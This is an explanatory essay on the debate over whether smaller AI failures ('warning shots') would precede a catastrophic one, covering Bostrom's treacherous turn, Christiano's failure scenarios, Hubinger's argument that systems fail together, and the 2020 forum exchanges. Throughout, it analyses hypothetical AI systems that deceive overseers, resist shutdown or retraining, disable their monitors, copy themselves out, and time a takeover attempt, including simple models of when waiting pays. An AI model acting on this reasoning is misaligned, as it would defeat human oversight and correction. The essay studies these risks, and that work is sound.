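# Will smaller AI disasters come before a catastrophic one? The dispute among researchers

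## The question, and what counts as a smaller disaster

People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether smaller disasters would come before a catastrophe. Some expect AI systems to fail repeatedly, with growing damage, before any failure from which humanity could not recover. Others expect little visible damage before such a failure. The dispute has run since at least 2019, mostly on the web forums LessWrong and the EA Forum and in published chat logs, and much of it comes from a handful of people.

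The best-known defenders of the first forecast are Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano imagined an automated corporation that takes the money and runs, and a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources and resists when its operators try to shut it down. In his story, both happen well before recovery becomes impossible. Shah defended the forecast because he expected AI reasoning to deepen smoothly, whereas he understood Eliezer Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change in kind. Their discussions were published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022).

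Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, hold the rival forecast. Daniel Filan, interviewing Christiano for his podcast AXRP (2021), bluntly described it as something "some people think": that "one day all humans will wake up dead". Yudkowsky and Soares are more guarded in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they say it is not easy to predict whether alarming events will come. They are confident only that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would not cause a disaster that people survive, so any survivable disaster would come from a much dumber system. They also do not expect harm to grow in proportion to ability, and remark that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

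A third position is that small failures will continue and no catastrophe will follow. The closest well-known view is in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place AI in the same category as electricity and the internet. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from its slow spread through the economy, and stresses the big gap between models and products. He and Kapoor take catastrophic risks seriously enough to discuss them, and their argument doesn't depend on ruling out a catastrophe. The third position makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a steady run of modest AI failures fits this position about as well as it fits Christiano's forecast.

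### Four different events

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an EA Forum post, criticizes the popular idea that AI will cause smaller disasters before a really big one, and that people who see them will change their minds. "Smaller disaster" can mean at least four things, and a forecaster can expect one while denying that another will happen. The examples that follow are invented.

A simple AI error can cause great harm. Suppose a hospital chain hands drug dosing to an AI system, which confuses milligrams with micrograms and kills four hundred patients over a weekend. The error involves no attempt to gain power or deceive anyone. Anyone who has seen complicated software fail can expect accidents like this and still doubt that an AI system will ever try to seize power and fail.

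The botched seizure of power is a separate event from the hospital deaths. For example, a system might copy itself onto rented servers, pay strangers to look after them and lock out its developer, but be stopped within a week because a bank clerk queries the payments. Somebody could expect this and not the hospital deaths because they think regulators test medical software hard and nobody watches for runaway copies. The opposite view is more common in the debate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for a system behaving well until it is strong enough to win. People who expect this to happen think a failed attempt is unlikely, but can easily accept that there will be dosing errors.

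Another case is misbehaviour that somebody catches before it does harm. For example, an engineer might read a model's logs, find a script the model wrote to switch off its own monitor, and delete it before anyone outside the company is affected. Yudkowsky expects this kind of case rather than a public disaster. In the scenario he sketched for Shah, a system at a laboratory visibly tries to manipulate people, there is an "enormous fuss", and the developers recognise the warning sign but have no means of fixing the underlying problem.

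An event can change minds without causing any damage. Suppose a model debates a finance minister on live television and persuades him to abandon his budget, and support for a halt to AI development doubles within a month. Someone could expect an event like this but no deaths. Someone else could expect the hospital deaths but no change in opinion, because the inquiry blames the vendor's testing and press coverage soon ends.

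Deliberate misuse is hard to classify. If a terrorist uses an AI model to design a pathogen, the result is an AI disaster in one sense, though the model did what its user asked. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post from the summer of 2026, argues that an AI-assisted pandemic could also kill millions without the public ever learning that AI was involved. Investigators have still not settled where COVID-19 came from, and showing that a pathogen's maker had help from an AI model would be even harder.

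### Decisive failures, visible disasters and precursors

A decisive failure is an AI failure after which humanity can no longer correct course, because it is extinct or has permanently lost control. The term is similar in meaning to "existential catastrophe", which Joseph Carlsmith borrows from the philosopher Toby Ord in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith worries about AI systems that make and carry out plans, and that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

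A decisive failure may not look like a disaster when it happens. Christiano is associated with the view that visible failures will come along the way, but half of his *What failure looks like* describes a world that drifts out of human control while people grow richer. This happens because machine learning optimizes for whatever is easy to measure, such as profit instead of value to customers, or a sense of security instead of actual security. He doubts there would be a single moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, another LessWrong post, similarly distinguishes extinction from the "point of no return", which people might pass happily without noticing.

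A visible disaster is an AI-caused event that does large, publicly known harm but falls short of a decisive failure. Forecasters choose their own thresholds for "large", so their forecasts can be compared only if they state them. Bensinger's threshold was an event about as sudden as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at least a tenth as shocking, tragic and deadly. A tenth of the deaths would be about 300.

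The remaining term depends on causes, and the cause in most of this debate is misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The French AI safety centre CeSIA notes in its textbook that researchers mostly use "alignment" in a narrower sense, to refer to a system's intent. Its example is a machine told to fetch coffee, which might follow the literal words, bring the coffee the way its owner likes it, or decide that tea would be healthier. A system that has the right aim but miscalculates is incompetent rather than misaligned in this sense.

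A precursor is an earlier, smaller failure with the same kind of cause as a later decisive one. The hospital deaths are a visible disaster, but they came from a confusion over units, so they would not be a precursor if the decisive failure turned out to be a seizure of power. The deleted script could well be a precursor, though it was never a disaster. Much of the dispute over real incidents arises because one side is counting disasters and the other is counting precursors.

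### What people mean by a warning shot

Most people in the debate use the phrase "warning shot", but they mean different things by it. The earliest use that later writers point to is in Christiano's essay of 17 March 2019. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* calls it the first in the AI safety literature but doesn't explain how anyone checked, and such an ordinary phrase may well have been used earlier. Christiano did not define it. He wrote that society might fail to muster a response until it had "a clear warning shot", and added that if people did well at stopping small failures early, they might get no medium-sized ones at all. People who cite him as predicting a series of growing disasters tend to leave out that second remark.

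Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, proposed a definition in 2020: an event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk from AI. He specified that more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive must change their minds. Christiano thought this standard was high and that COVID-19 would probably not meet it for pandemics. Kokotajlo soon allowed that a series of minor events might have the same effect as a single shock.

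The EA Forum's *Warning shot* entry defines the term differently, as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. By that definition, COVID-19 is a doubtful warning shot even for pandemics, though Soares calls it one in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) while complaining that almost nothing came of it. The entry suggests "warning sign" for events of any size that raise concern, and "fire alarm" for a sign that makes the danger common knowledge, but notes that people use all three terms interchangeably.

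AISafety.info gives the example of a human-level system that tries to take over a data centre, but people stop it before it does significant harm. AISafety.info counts this as a warning shot in the broad sense it prefers. Kokotajlo would count it if enough sceptics changed their minds. The EA Forum's definition excludes it because no global catastrophe took place. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* requires more than half of policy-makers to want to stop AI development. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists several conditions for a warning shot that leads to effective action, including that it comes early enough, happens suddenly, surprises people and turns them against further AI development. People must also believe that AI caused it, even if it did not. "There will be no warning shots" is therefore a bolder prediction under some of these definitions than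 under others.

A warning shot is most usefully defined by its effect on people, as an AI-caused event that makes many relevant people much more worried about decisive failure. How much damage the event does and whether the worry leads to sensible policy are separate questions.

### Gradual and fast takeoff

Much of the disagreement about disasters depends on an older one about how fast AI will become powerful. "Takeoff" is the transition from AI with modest effects to AI with overwhelming power. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Christiano proposed an economic test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

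An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than any rate the world economy has sustained, so "slow" takeoff is a misleading term and "gradual" is better. In a gradual takeoff, AI's power and its effects on the world grow over years, and each stage is visible. A fast takeoff takes days to months.

The visibility condition matters because smooth technical progress does not guarantee that it is met. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest, and notes that the AI-driven part can grow steadily for years before anyone sees it in the total. In a made-up example, the AI-driven part starts at 0.1 per cent of output and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent a year. The whole economy then grows by about 4.4 per cent in the fifth year, which a statistician might attribute to an ordinary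 good year, and by about 30 per cent in the tenth.

In a gradual takeoff, widely used AI systems can do real damage for years before they can overpower humanity. This leaves time for smaller disasters but does not make them certain. A fast takeoff shrinks that period to almost nothing. Christiano wrote that if takeoff were fast enough, his expectations would start to resemble the usual picture of sudden catastrophe, with the trouble unfolding inside one laboratory.

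### Why the answer matters

If AI failures start small and grow, people can learn from them by trial and error, as they did with aircraft and rockets. But if the first serious failure leaves no chance to try again, they have to get things right beforehand, without a full-scale test. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Apollo 1, the spacecraft whose cabin caught fire in a launch rehearsal in January 1967, killing its crew of three. NASA's engineers understood every component, traced the probable cause to worn insulation on a wire near a leaky coolant line, and went on to succeed in six of seven attempted moon landings. They could learn from the failure because others survived it and because they could find out what had gone wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers lack the understanding to do the same, since the usual remedy for a misbehaving model is to retrain it until the behaviour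 becomes rare. If they are right, a series of growing failures would help less than its defenders hope, though it would still be far better than no series at all.

### The recorded cases

- 2020: Kokotajlo asks which events could serve as warning shots, and he and Christiano dispute whether a failed takeover attempt is likely.
- Late 2021 to March 2022: MIRI publishes its dialogues, in which Yudkowsky argues with Christiano over takeoff speeds, and with Shah over warnings that developers see and cannot act on. Richard Ngo and Jaan Tallinn add comments to the exchange with Shah.
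- 2022: Carlsmith's report, one of several attempts in these years to put probabilities on the question. A few researchers also make bets.
- 2023: Microsoft's Bing Chat threatens users, and observers disagree about whether this was a precursor.
- 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares restate their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in the same year as *AI as Normal Technology*.
- July 2026: AI agents from OpenAI break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and both sides claim the breach as evidence.

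## Accidents and adversaries: what each would show beforehand

Whether smaller disasters would come first depends largely on why the catastrophic one happens. In an accident, an error, a malfunction or a badly specified task causes harm, and the system doesn't try to hide it. In an adversarial failure, the system causes harm by working against its overseers, and it chooses when to act. Errors happen whenever the conditions for them arise, which is usually in small settings long before large ones. An adversarial system has reason to avoid small confrontations that it would lose and that would alert people.

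Chapter 8 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and Christiano's 2019 essay set out most of the terms of the argument.

### Bostrom's treacherous turn

Bostrom's chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" contains a short story, which also circulates separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In the story, AI systems spread through transport, industry, homes and armies, and mostly do what people want. Mishaps include a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic and a military drone firing at civilians. Investigators trace these to errors of judgement by the AI. Some people call for regulation and others for smarter systems, which do make fewer mistakes. People conclude from real data that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

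A group of researchers then begins to succeed at building a general machine intelligence. They test it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm, and it behaves better the more intelligent they make it. Anyone who still worries is in a weak position, because earlier alarmists were wrong, the trend is against them, and industries and careers depend on going ahead. The researchers release the system, and it destroys them.

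Bostrom calls this reversal the treacherous turn. He argues that greater intelligence makes a system safer up to some point and more dangerous beyond it, and that the change comes without warning or provocation.

*Preparing for a warning shot*, an EA Forum post, associates Bostrom with the early view that there would be no meaningful warnings. His story does include many early disasters, but they aren't precursors because the later catastrophe has a different cause. The drone killed civilians because its judgement was poor, whereas the catastrophe comes from a system with excellent judgement and the wrong aims. Engineers who fix the drone learn nothing about the later system and become overconfident.

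In Bostrom's story, the accident rate falls per unit of use, so the total number of accidents could still rise. If AI-driven trucks crash a tenth as often per mile but cover a hundred times as many miles, there will be ten times as many crashes. A rise in the total therefore wouldn't refute Bostrom's story, and a fall would do little to confirm it.

He also warns against assuming that the turn can only be a hostile system waiting to act. An AI might accept being shut down by its programmers if it expects them to give its successor a similar utility function (the quantity it tries to maximise). It might even malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers who study the failure, so that they trust the next design more. A careful investigation of this visible failure would then make things worse.

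Bostrom has another version in which the system deceives nobody at first. Its final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and for a long time the best way to do this is to give helpful answers, have a delightful personality and make a lot of money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's pleasure centres would work more reliably. Until then its good behaviour was sincere, so no inspection could have found a hostile plan. I don't think even this case, which looks like the worst one for anyone who hopes for precursors, rules them out. The goal was badly specified all along, and a weaker system might have exploited the same flaw more crudely, such as by flattering the sponsor or keeping bad news from him.

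In *Superintelligence*, a review essay that shares its main title with Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) accepts that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to expect one. He complains that Bostrom's whole chapter shows doom to be possible but leaves readers with the impression that it is probable. He argues that future AI systems will not be random picks from the space of possible minds, because people will build them, teach them and work with them. He also proposes studying systems well below human level to find out under what conditions agents make such a turn and whether their relationship with their makers affects it.

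How much such experiments could show depends on what triggers the turn. If a system turns when it is strong compared with its surroundings, experimenters can put a weak system in a toy world where it is the strongest thing and watch whether it turns. If it turns when it discovers a new way to reach its goal, as in the story of the sponsor, the toy world would have to make that discovery possible.

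### Christiano's two kinds of failure

Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* to replace the stereotype of a single malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. His story has two parts, and he expects earlier failures in both.

Part I describes a slow loss of human control caused by optimising whatever is easy to measure. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever score best. The measures are good enough for a while, but eventually companies profit mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, and committing extortion and theft, while police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them.

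These failures begin as accidents, because each system does what its measure rewards. Christiano expects people to recognise the early cases and deal with them by improving the measures and restricting the worst abuses. Part I therefore implies many precursors, with the same cause as the eventual loss of control. But as the problems become too complicated for human reasoning, people use more machine learning to correct them, and it optimises some easy measure of its own. The same process also makes people less able to notice problems, for example when lawmakers optimise legislation to look helpful and end up with ever more convincing stories about where the world is going. The evidence of failure therefore becomes less clear as the failure grows, which is nearly the opposite of a series of growing disasters.

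Part II is about systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and performing well is a good way for such a system to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce these systems, but finds it very plausible that it would by default. In his scenario, they first gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. Occasionally one fails catastrophically, as with the runaway corporation and the law enforcement system that resists decommissioning.

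In Christiano's scenario, the decisive failure comes later, once humanity could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. The systems then have more to gain from improving their position after a catastrophe than from going along with existing institutions. Christiano expects the trigger to be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong in response and make the shock worse. This puts more systems in conditions unlike those they were trained in, and they fail too.

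The failures of single systems in Part II of *What failure looks like* are precursors in the full sense, and some would be visible disasters. Part II also gives a reason they might stop occurring. If developers give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for getting influence. As people catch and remove the clumsy systems, the less clumsy ones remain. This fits Christiano's remark that good work on small failures might prevent any medium-sized ones. He also describes a variant with no overt catastrophe, in which military leaders issue an order and find it ignored, and their attempts to respond run into the same problem.

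Readers objected that the AI systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a collapse, and so would police one another. But those systems might expect humans to take back their influence eventually, or expect to seize more during a collapse than they could earn in stable times. If the objection is right, the influential systems would restrain the rash ones, and there would be fewer precursors as well as fewer catastrophes.

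Christiano sees no sharp distinction between a system pursuing a measure that has broken down and a system that was never pursuing the measure. Accidents and adversaries would therefore be harder to tell apart in an investigation than in theory. For example, a police system that hides complaints could be either kind.

### Why accidents imply precursors

Accidental errors do not depend on how much is at stake. A hospital AI system that confuses milligrams with micrograms would make the same mistake whether it ran in one ward or forty, and most hospital chains would try it in one ward first. For such an error to cause a catastrophe with no smaller accidents before it, something would have to prevent the error whenever the stakes were low.

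A simple illustration shows how strong this reasoning can be. Its numbers are invented, and nothing guarantees that AI accidents follow the rule. Suppose that the number of accidents that kill at least *x* people is

N(x) = k · x^(−a),

where *k* sets the overall number of accidents and *a* sets how quickly they become rarer with size. For an accident *M* times larger, the ratio is

N(x) / N(Mx) = M^a.

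If *x* is a thousand deaths and *M* is a million, the larger accident kills a billion people. When *a* is 1, there are a million accidents of at least a thousand deaths for every one that kills a billion. When *a* is 0.5, large accidents are much more common relative to small ones, but there are still a thousand such accidents for every one that kills a billion, and about 32 of the thousand kill at least a million people.

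The ratio gives the number of accidents but not their order. If the order is random and *a* is 0.5, there is a one in a thousand chance that the first accident to kill at least a thousand people is also the one that kills a billion. The chance that fewer than ten smaller ones come before it is about 1 per cent. The ratio would be as low as four only if *a* were about 0.1. Someone who expects the catastrophe to be a larger version of an ordinary accident should therefore expect many visible disasters beforehand.

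The calculation fails if the catastrophe does not come from the same distribution as the smaller accidents. Many kinds of accident can do only limited damage. A truck can only hit what is on the road, so truck crashes, however many, are poor evidence about an event that kills a billion people. Something that could kill a billion people may also have no small version.

Accidents can also be linked. A power grid might have a thousand automated controllers, each of which fails on one day in a thousand. If they fail independently, about one fails each day, and engineers get used to repairing them. If they all share a flaw triggered by a single rare condition, nothing happens for nearly three years on average, and then all thousand fail at once. The average number of failures is the same, but only the independent failures give engineers any practice. The cascade in Part II falls between these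 cases, since people would have seen individual systems fail without learning how many could fail together.

Speed of deployment matters for the same reason. If the hospital chain installs its dosing system in every ward on the same morning, no small accident will come before the large one. A distribution estimated from old systems also may not cover new ones, because the record of old systems contains no trial of a capability that none of them had. Gradual takeoff eases both problems by allowing more time between small deployments and large ones.

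The remaining exception is a system that chooses when to fail. Past accidents can't show how often it will do so, because its choice depends on what it expects to gain.

### When an adversary would wait

A weak system has reasons to behave well even if its aims conflict with those of its developers. *Treacherous Turn*, a LessWrong page on Bostrom's idea, describes two thresholds of ability at which this may change. At one, the system becomes able to take what it wants by force, when it previously did better by cooperating and trading. It also has reason to seem friendly until it reaches the other, where it can resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals.

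A simple model, again only an illustration, shows when a system would act or wait. Success at seizing control is worth 1 to the system and failure is worth 0. If it acts today, its chance of success is *p*. If it waits, it has a chance *s* of surviving unaltered, and if it does, it will later have a 0.9 chance of success. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × *s*, and the system acts today only if *p* is greater than that.

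The system acts only if its chance of success today is above 0.855 when *s* is 0.95, or above 0.18 when *s* is 0.2. The table gives the results for systems that act as soon as they reach the threshold.

| Chance of surviving unaltered | Threshold for acting | Failed attempts expected per success | Chance of at least one failure before the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.17 | 14.5% |
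| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 4.6 | 82% |

The number of failed attempts per success is (1 − *p*) / *p*. Most takeovers in the top row succeed at the first try, as in Bostrom's story, while in the bottom row people would probably see several failures first. The systems in both rows are equally hostile and differ only in how safely they can wait.

Takeoff speed affects this. Suppose developers have a one-in-ten chance each month of retraining or replacing a given system. If the system has to wait two weeks for better odds, its chance of surviving unaltered is about 0.95. If it has to wait fifteen months, the chance is about 0.2. So even if developers retrain and replace systems at the same rate, a fast takeoff would put them in the top row of the table and a gradual one in the bottom row.

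The model rests on generous assumptions:

- The system knows its own odds, and has one later opportunity.
- A failed attempt is no worse for it than being altered, and quiet service under human control is worth nothing.
- Each attempt is independent of the others and has the same chance of success.
- Humans do not react to a failed attempt.

The last assumption is the least realistic, and dropping it can change the result in either direction. After one failed attempt, developers would probably search their other systems and tighten security, which would make every later attempt less likely to succeed and might prevent a takeover. But if they also began replacing systems more often, the remaining hostile ones would have less reason to wait. It is also doubtful that the attempts would be independent, because copies of one model might all make the same attempt and fail for the same reason. In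 2020, researchers disagreed about how similar AI systems would be.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a related choice and reaches a different conclusion about waiting. In the model, an AI earns a reward *r* at every step while it runs, values later rewards slightly less than earlier ones, and faces a fixed chance at each step that humans will shut it down. It can remove that risk permanently by confronting them, but takes a one-time loss if it does. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, staying under human control is worth about 50*r*. Confrontation is worth 99*r* minus the one-time loss, so the AI does better by confronting humans whenever that loss is below roughly 49*r*.

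In this model, the AI should confront humans immediately or never. Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds, so the AI has no reason to wait for better odds. That assumption also rules out failed attempts, which means the model can't be used to predict warning shots. As in the simpler model, a greater risk of shutdown makes confrontation more attractive.

Saklakov also considers the case where both sides are rational and know each other's incentives. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting, there is no stable peace, because either the AI attacks or the humans shut it down first. A treacherous turn depends on the humans not knowing the AI's incentives, so the AI has a reason to hide them and its overseers have a reason to discover them.

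### Why an adversary might fail early

The main argument against a perfectly timed turn is that developers often retrain and replace their models. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that the classic picture assumed a single system pursuing a coherent strategy over a long period. A model that expects to lose its present aims before it could win might make a clumsy or partial attempt while it still can, such as taking over a laboratory to give itself more computing power.

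This is the low-survival case in the table. Its strength is that good behaviour only reduces the risk that developers shut a model down for misbehaving, and they will still retire it when they have something better. The argument applies only to a model that cares about what happens after it is replaced, understands that the replacement is coming and has some chance of success.

It also requires that the successor have different aims. Bostrom's AI was indifferent to termination because its successor would pursue the same goals. To include this in the model above, let *u* be the value to the system of being replaced. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × *s* + (1 − *s*) × *u*. With *s* at 0.2 and *u* at 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.18 to 0.58, and the expected number of failures per success falls from 4.6 to about 0.7. If the successor would serve the system's aims just as well, *u* is 0.9 and the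 threshold is 0.9 however often developers replace their models. *Preparing for a warning shot* similarly concedes that a model confident it can pass its aims on to the next models might do that instead of risking an early attempt.

Goertzel suspects that self-preservation is a human or biological idea that people project onto machines. He argues that AI systems free to create very different successors might outcompete those that try to preserve themselves as they are. An AI without that drive would have little reason to act rashly to avoid being replaced, and would be less likely to fit Bostrom's account of a system that protects its goals until it can win.

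A hostile system might also misjudge its odds. *Preparing for a warning shot* calls AI capabilities "jagged", meaning that a system can be extremely good at some things and very weak at others. A system could be brilliant at computer security but fail to understand how a bank or an army would respond. It might then act long before it had a good chance of succeeding.

Misjudgement matters more when there are many systems. Suppose a hundred independent systems each have a 0.3 chance of success, well below the 0.855 threshold for acting, but each has a 2 per cent chance of overrating itself enough to act. The chance that at least one tries is about 87 per cent, and any one attempt would probably fail. Systems that underrate themselves don't cancel this out, because they only wait longer. The first attempt would tend to come from the most overconfident system, and it could expose those still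 waiting.

There are two good replies. First, if the systems are copies of one model, they would probably share the same misjudgement, so a hundred copies would give little more chance of an early failure than one. Second, a system that badly overrates its abilities may be too weak to do much damage, and its attempt may leave only a puzzling log entry. That would be a precursor but hardly a visible disaster, and developers might well record it as a malfunction.

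Systems with different aims have a further reason to act early, because a rival might take over while they wait. The model counts a rival's takeover as just as bad for a system as being altered, so every rival lowers *s*. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a possible exception, an AI at a second-tier laboratory that expects a general AI uprising in a few years and behaves well in training so that it can survive and take part. A system that expects a share in a joint takeover can wait, although the value of that share depends on whether the AIs can coordinate and trade with one another.

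*Scheming AIs* also describes an AI that behaves well in order to gain power later, despite a low chance of success, because the possible gain is so large. The model above suggests that a large possible gain makes an AI more willing to try at some point, but that it will make a reckless early attempt only if it expects to lose its chance, because the gain is equally large later.

*Preparing for a warning shot* adds that AI progress might stall or slow, which would leave more time for something to go wrong short of a total loss of control. It says that its reasons make warning shots more probable than early discussions implied, but do not show that high-profile ones are likely. It defines a warning shot as a public display of misalignment that falls short of an existential catastrophe, so a failed attempt that stayed inside a laboratory would not count.

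The act-or-wait model has the same limitation, since it counts attempts but does not estimate deaths. An attempt with an 18 per cent chance of success might end with a ruined power grid or with an engineer revoking a password. Frequent replacement is therefore a stronger reason to expect precursors than to expect visible disasters. Accidents, by contrast, could easily kill thousands of people but would reveal little about the decisive failure if it is a treacherous turn.

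## The 2020 exchange over failed takeover attempts

An AI system that tried to seize power and failed would be one of the clearest possible precursors to a catastrophe. In 2020, several researchers argued over whether to expect such a failed attempt, mostly in comments on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo raised the question in March. The argument continued under a post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger about how similar advanced AI systems would be to one another, and under Daniel Filan's write-up of his conversation with Rohin Shah.

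### The narrow range

Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, asked what events would change the minds of more than half the sceptics. His example was an AI about as smart as a very smart politician, which escapes, tries to take over the world and gets no further than North Korea before people stop it. He thought such events unlikely because only a very narrow range of ability lies between a system too weak to do frightening damage and one too strong to fail at a takeover. He also thought a system inside that range would probably know it was there and wait.

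In a fast takeoff, AI would cross this range too quickly for many systems to fail in it, but in a gradual one, thousands of copies might spend months there. Kokotajlo's case would then depend almost entirely on the claim that they would wait.

Christiano asked whether the range was also narrow for humans. He found this plausible if only seizing a country counted as the frightening event, but not if killing many people or badly scaring those who heard about it also counted. The human comparison supports his view, because one person with a truck can kill dozens of people but has no prospect of seizing power. Among humans, the gap between being able to kill and being able to take over is very large.

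Kokotajlo replied that almost nobody could get close to taking over the world, and that very few of the people who might be able to are also motivated and reckless enough to try. But he agreed that plenty of people are able and willing to do evil things, and that if evil acts were enough, the range would not be narrow for humans or for AI. He traced the disagreement to his own definition. He said an AI would almost have to attempt a takeover to convert half the sceptics, because after anything less they would say that a single AI had embezzled some funds and most AIs behaved as intended. Smaller crimes, he thought, might convert a tenth of them.

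So the lower end of the range depends on what frightens people, and the upper end depends on how well the world is defended. A system that could overpower a poorly defended world might fail in one where banks, armies and laboratories already use AI to look for intruders.

Kokotajlo thought the most plausible failed attempt would come from a system that gambles because it has little to gain from waiting. It would try to escape and take over with a 1 per cent chance of success, get part of the way and lose. He gave something like this a probability of about 5 per cent.

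Other commenters suggested stranger systems. One that did not understand that it runs on a particular machine might wreck its own data centre during an attack. Another might violently seize whatever it needed to control its own reward signal, then do nothing. Kokotajlo found these not very plausible, partly because such a system might disable itself before it had frightened anyone. When he asked for a probability, the commenter who had proposed them put the whole class at 2 to 10 per cent. Another suggestion was an AI that cares only about the next hour and wants its own computer case damaged. It would have no reason to wait for better odds, and might hack a nuclear weapon and aim it at itself.

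### What is left after developers fix the visible failures

Christiano expected AI systems to cause many problems short of an attempted takeover. AI employees would embezzle, AI assistants would threaten and manipulate their users, and AI soldiers would desert. Most systems would behave most of the time, but occasionally one would fail spectacularly, and most people would come to recognize that there was a serious problem.

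In the same comment, Christiano gave a probability of "maybe 10-20%?" to a scenario he attributed to Kokotajlo, in which AI motivations are totally unified. Every system wants to take over the world, so the only frightening thing anyone could see beforehand is a failed attempt. Christiano thought this pretty unlikely but possibly an important risk. The figure is not his probability of an AI takeover or of a failed attempt. Kokotajlo replied that he had not been imagining total unity, and had only assumed that minor failures would not convince enough people.

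Christiano thought it much more likely that developers would gradually stamp out all the other failures and be left with only the patient, treacherous ones. An invented example shows how this could mislead people. Suppose a hundred AI models are misaligned, of which ninety are impulsive and ten are patient, and each year developers find and fix half of the remaining impulsive ones. After five years, about three impulsive models are left and the number of incidents has fallen by 97 per cent. All ten patient models remain and make up nearly four fifths of those still misaligned.

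The example assumes that fixing an impulsive model does nothing about a patient one. If both come from the same flaw in training, correcting that flaw removes the patient models too. Christiano said that whether the early failures worked as a warning would depend entirely on how far people were willing to generalise from them. He therefore forecast many visible failures, followed by a quiet period that could be either success or the most dangerous stage.

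### Hubinger's argument that AI systems will go wrong together

Systems have reasons not to wait if developers may replace them or rivals may act before them. Hubinger's argument would remove both reasons. He expected advanced AI systems to be alike, above all in whether they are aligned, and he argued for it in steps:

1. Training an advanced AI costs far more than running it, so its developer can run many copies and adapt them to new jobs instead of training a new system for each.
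2. Training a competitor is expensive enough that most organisations will buy or license the existing system.
3. Those that do compete, such as a state that distrusts another state's AI, will copy the method that worked, because a failed training run costs so much.
4. Developers will build later systems out of the first one or with its help, and these will tend to inherit its alignment or misalignment.
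5. Reckless groups will eventually be able to afford something like the first system, but by then the leading systems will be far ahead of it.

If the first advanced system is deceptive and its developers miss this during training, its copies and descendants will be deceptive too, leaving no well-behaved AI systems to expose them. A system facing replacement could expect a successor with similar aims, and would not have to move before a rival. All of them could wait for the best moment and turn against humans together, as in the cascade Christiano described in 2019. Hubinger also thought a coordinated attempt was less likely to be botched. This scenario does not require a fast takeoff. He found it quite plausible that takeoff would be slow and involve many organisations, all using AI systems with much the same alignment.

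Hubinger's argument depends most on his claim that competitors will copy the first success, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are a hundred AI products, each with a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, it is virtually certain that some products are misaligned and some are not. If all hundred run on one model that determines whether they are aligned, there is a 90 per cent chance that all are fine, a 10 per cent chance that all are misaligned, and no chance of a mixture. With five independent models behind twenty products each, the chance of a mixture is 41 per cent and the chance that all are misaligned is one in 100,000. The outcome therefore depends on whether the few developers at the frontier make independent mistakes, and hardly at all on the number of products.

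One commenter noted that the main fighter aircraft of the Second World War were very similar, because rivals in direct competition tend to settle on the same design. Another pointed out that the Manhattan Project developed two kinds of atomic bomb at once because nobody was sure which would work better. Both examples are little evidence about AI systems' aims, since aircraft and bombs have none.

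### Differences in task, access and version

Shah agreed that AI systems would probably share their algorithms, but he didn't think they would therefore share their alignment, because developers fine-tune a model (train it further) for each kind of work, as they were already doing with OpenAI's GPT-3. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning only points it to the right task and doesn't change whether it is trying to do what people want. He thought this would hold for systems that pursue their own goals fairly coherently, but said he was pretty uncertain.

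If Shah is right, similar models in different jobs could go wrong in different ways. A sales agent might learn to bully customers while a bookkeeping agent built on the same model behaves well. People would get a warning from the bullying, but mainly about sales training, and an investigation could miss a deceptive aim in the shared model. One commenter imagined more varied systems, with chatbots trained to imitate text alongside agents trained by trial and error to make money. Systems that different would have trouble understanding one another, let alone coordinating, and any of them might reveal the danger.

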